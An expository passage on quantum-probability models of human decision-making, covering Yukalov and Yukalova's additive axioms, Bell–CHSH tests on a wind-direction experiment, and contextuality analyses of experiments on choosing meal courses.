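A compact quantum description of behaviour could be useful even if the brain is classical, much as people describe a computer program without mentioning transistors. Tull and Ozawa's theorem confirms that a classical description of people's answers exists, but that description may be long and uninformative. The QQ equality is a numerical prediction with no fitted parameters, so Yukalov overstates his complaint when he writes that no purely quantum model of decision making has ever predicted numerical data.

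### Yukalov's theory without a Hilbert space

In September 2026, Yukalov and Elizaveta Yukalova took the simpler path. Yukalov and Yukalova (2026), in *Emotions as intrinsic colored noise in biological systems*, compare emotions to noise that pushes choices in a particular direction on average. They state the theory in five axioms:

1. Each alternative has a probability p between 0 and 1, and the probabilities add up to 1.
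2. These probabilities put the alternatives in order of preference.
3. Each alternative has a utility factor f between 0 and 1, and the utility factors add up to 1.
4. Each alternative has an attraction factor q between −f and 1 − f.
5. The probability is the sum of the two factors, p = f + q.

The alternation law follows as before, and the quarter law again comes from midpoints. Unlike those of the Hilbert-space version with prospects of length 1, these axioms are consistent with nonzero attraction factors.

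The axioms exclude almost nothing. The second adds no restriction because numbers are already ordered. The fourth follows from the first and the fifth, and any probability can be written as f + q. Only the rules for calculating f and for choosing the sign and size of q can be tested.

A second article, *Dynamic probabilistic decision networks* (Yukalov and Yukalova, 2026), gives three reasons for adding the two factors: psychologists generally treat emotion and reasoning as additive, the two take place in different parts of the brain, and p must equal f when emotion is absent. The evidence about the brain is disputed. Yukalov's 2023 review mentions arguments that no brain area is specifically emotional or cognitive. Even if emotion and reasoning did take place in separate parts of the brain, that would not imply that their effects on probability add.

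The third reason does rule out the product p = fq, which is zero when q is zero. It does not rule out multiplying the odds, f/(1 − f), by a factor that equals 1 when emotion is absent. This alternative has the advantage that it never gives a probability above 1 or below 0. If the factor is 3 for an attractive option and 1/3 for an unattractive one, it agrees with the quarter law at f = 0.5. The three experiments by Tversky and Shafir then allow a comparison:

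| Choice | f | Adding or subtracting 0.25 | Multiplying or dividing the odds by 3 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a second gamble | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Buy the holiday | 0.555 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Cooperate | 0.095 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

The two rules do about equally well on the gamble and the holiday, but addition does much better on cooperation. This gives Yukalov and Yukalova some empirical support that their general arguments lack, although that support comes from one experiment.

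The rest of both articles concerns networks of people who exchange information and imitate one another, and it doesn't use projectors. In simulations, their choices may settle down, oscillate or become chaotic. In the version of the Allais paradox that Yukalov and Yukalova simulate, departures from the rational choice shrink as people share information.

Yukalov's theory therefore predicts the same choice frequencies without the Hilbert space. But removing the Hilbert space also removes state reduction, which connects one answer to the next. The five axioms contain no such rule, so a classical theory of question order would have to add one.

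### Bell tests for joint decisions

A classical process can reproduce any ordinary sequence of answers, so evidence against classical models has to come from a different kind of data. Tull and Ozawa suggest testing decisions with two parts that a person makes together. They apply a theorem about measurements on separated particles, which the physicist John Bell proved in 1964.

An experiment on wind directions by Diederik Aerts and his colleagues illustrates the idea. Participants chose two directions that best represented "two different wind directions". One direction came from either north and south or east and west. The other came from either north-east and south-west or south-east and north-west. This gave four versions of the task. In each one, people could choose directions either 45 or 135 degrees apart:

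| First choice | Second choice | Share choosing directions 135 degrees apart |
|---|---|---|
| North or south | North-east or south-west | 0.80 |
| East or west | North-east or south-west | 0.80 |
| East or west | South-east or north-west | 0.82 |
| North or south | South-east or north-west | 0.82 |

Suppose each person has a fixed preference within each pair of directions, whichever version they receive. Someone who prefers north must also prefer south-west for the first version to give 135 degrees. The second version then requires east, the third north-west, and the fourth south, which contradicts north. At most three of the four versions can therefore give 135 degrees, so the four shares cannot add up to more than 3. This is a form of the Bell–CHSH inequality, named after Bell, Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. The limit also holds for random answers if each part of the answer depends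 only on the person's state and its own question. The observed shares add up to 3.24, and a quantum model with an entangled state can reach 3.41.

The argument assumes that the options for one direction do not influence the choice of the other. If this were true, the share choosing north would not depend on the second pair of options. In the experiment, 68% chose north when the second pair was north-east and south-west, but 59% did when it was south-east and north-west. The share choosing north-east changed more, from 38% when the other options were north and south to 55% when they were east and west. Tull and Ozawa point out that these shifts rule out every model with separate parts, whether classical or quantum. They find the same problem in the other experiments on combined concepts that they examine.

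Even a clean violation would exclude only some classical models. Tull and Ozawa prove that if neither question affects the answer rates for the other, a classical Markov process can still reproduce the data. In this process, the person makes the two decisions one after the other, and the second depends on the first question and its answer. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter has to argue that the mind handles the two decisions separately. In physics, experimenters can put particles so far apart that no signal has time to pass between them, but two decisions in one mind cannot be separated this way.

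### Allowing for influence

Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala developed a criterion called Contextuality-by-Default for data with such influences. It tests whether answers to the same question differ across contexts by more than the changes in their overall frequencies require. In the wind experiment, the limit of 3 rises by the total shift in the four choice rates, which is 0.09 + 0.02 + 0.17 + 0.06 = 0.34. The observed total of 3.24 is below the new limit of 3.34, so direct influence is enough to explain it.

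Kang shows that when two questions are asked in both orders, the data are contextual by this criterion only if the gap between the two disagreement rates exceeds the total change in the ratings. In the Clinton–Gore poll, the gap is 0.003, while the ratings in the full tables change by 0.05 and 0.10. The QQ equality is the pattern that best supports projectors, but when it holds exactly, the gap is zero, so the data cannot be contextual and the test finds nothing non-classical.

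Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues (2018), in *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, did find contextual data, in experiments with 6,192 participants. In one, people chose two courses of a meal for a fictional Alice, who wanted one high-calorie and one low-calorie dish. Some chose a starter and a main course, others a main course and a dessert, and others a dessert and a starter. If each course had a fixed calorie level, high or low, at most two of these three pairs could combine a high-calorie dish with a low-calorie one. The instructions made all three pairs do so, one more than fixed levels allow.

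The choice rates changed much less than that. The share choosing soup or a burger hardly depended on the other course, but the share choosing cake was 65% with a starter and 34% with a main course. The total shift was 0.32, so the data counted as contextual. Four of the other five experiments had the same result. In the fifth, which used coloured figures, the choice rates shifted by 1.49 in total, so direct influence was enough to explain the data. An earlier experiment by Cervantes and Dzhafarov, about characters from Andersen's *The Snow Queen*, also produced contextual data.

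The meal experiment has an obvious classical explanation. *Contextuality in Human Decision Making in the Presence of Direct Influences* (Yearsley and Halliwell, 2019) suggests that a person picks the first course at random and then takes the opposite calorie level for the second. The first choice then determines the second, but each dish remains equally popular in every context, so a test that measures only changes in popularity cannot detect the influence. The survey software also rejected answers that broke Alice's rule, so the perfect opposition came from the instructions rather than from how people naturally choose.

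Basieva and colleagues claim that the answers in one context form a whole that cannot be broken down into separate responses plus changes in their frequencies. They do not present their results as proof that the mind is quantum. Their criterion uses only classical probability theory, and they accept that ordinary psychological models can produce contextual data. Yearsley and Halliwell doubt that any psychological experiment could completely rule out direct influence.

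Tull and Ozawa are more hopeful and propose experiments with separate stimuli. For example, each person could watch a video and answer one question about its sound (whether it is loud or whether it is far away) and one about its image (whether it is red or whether it is natural). Experimenters would first check whether changing the question about the image affects how often people give each answer about the sound.
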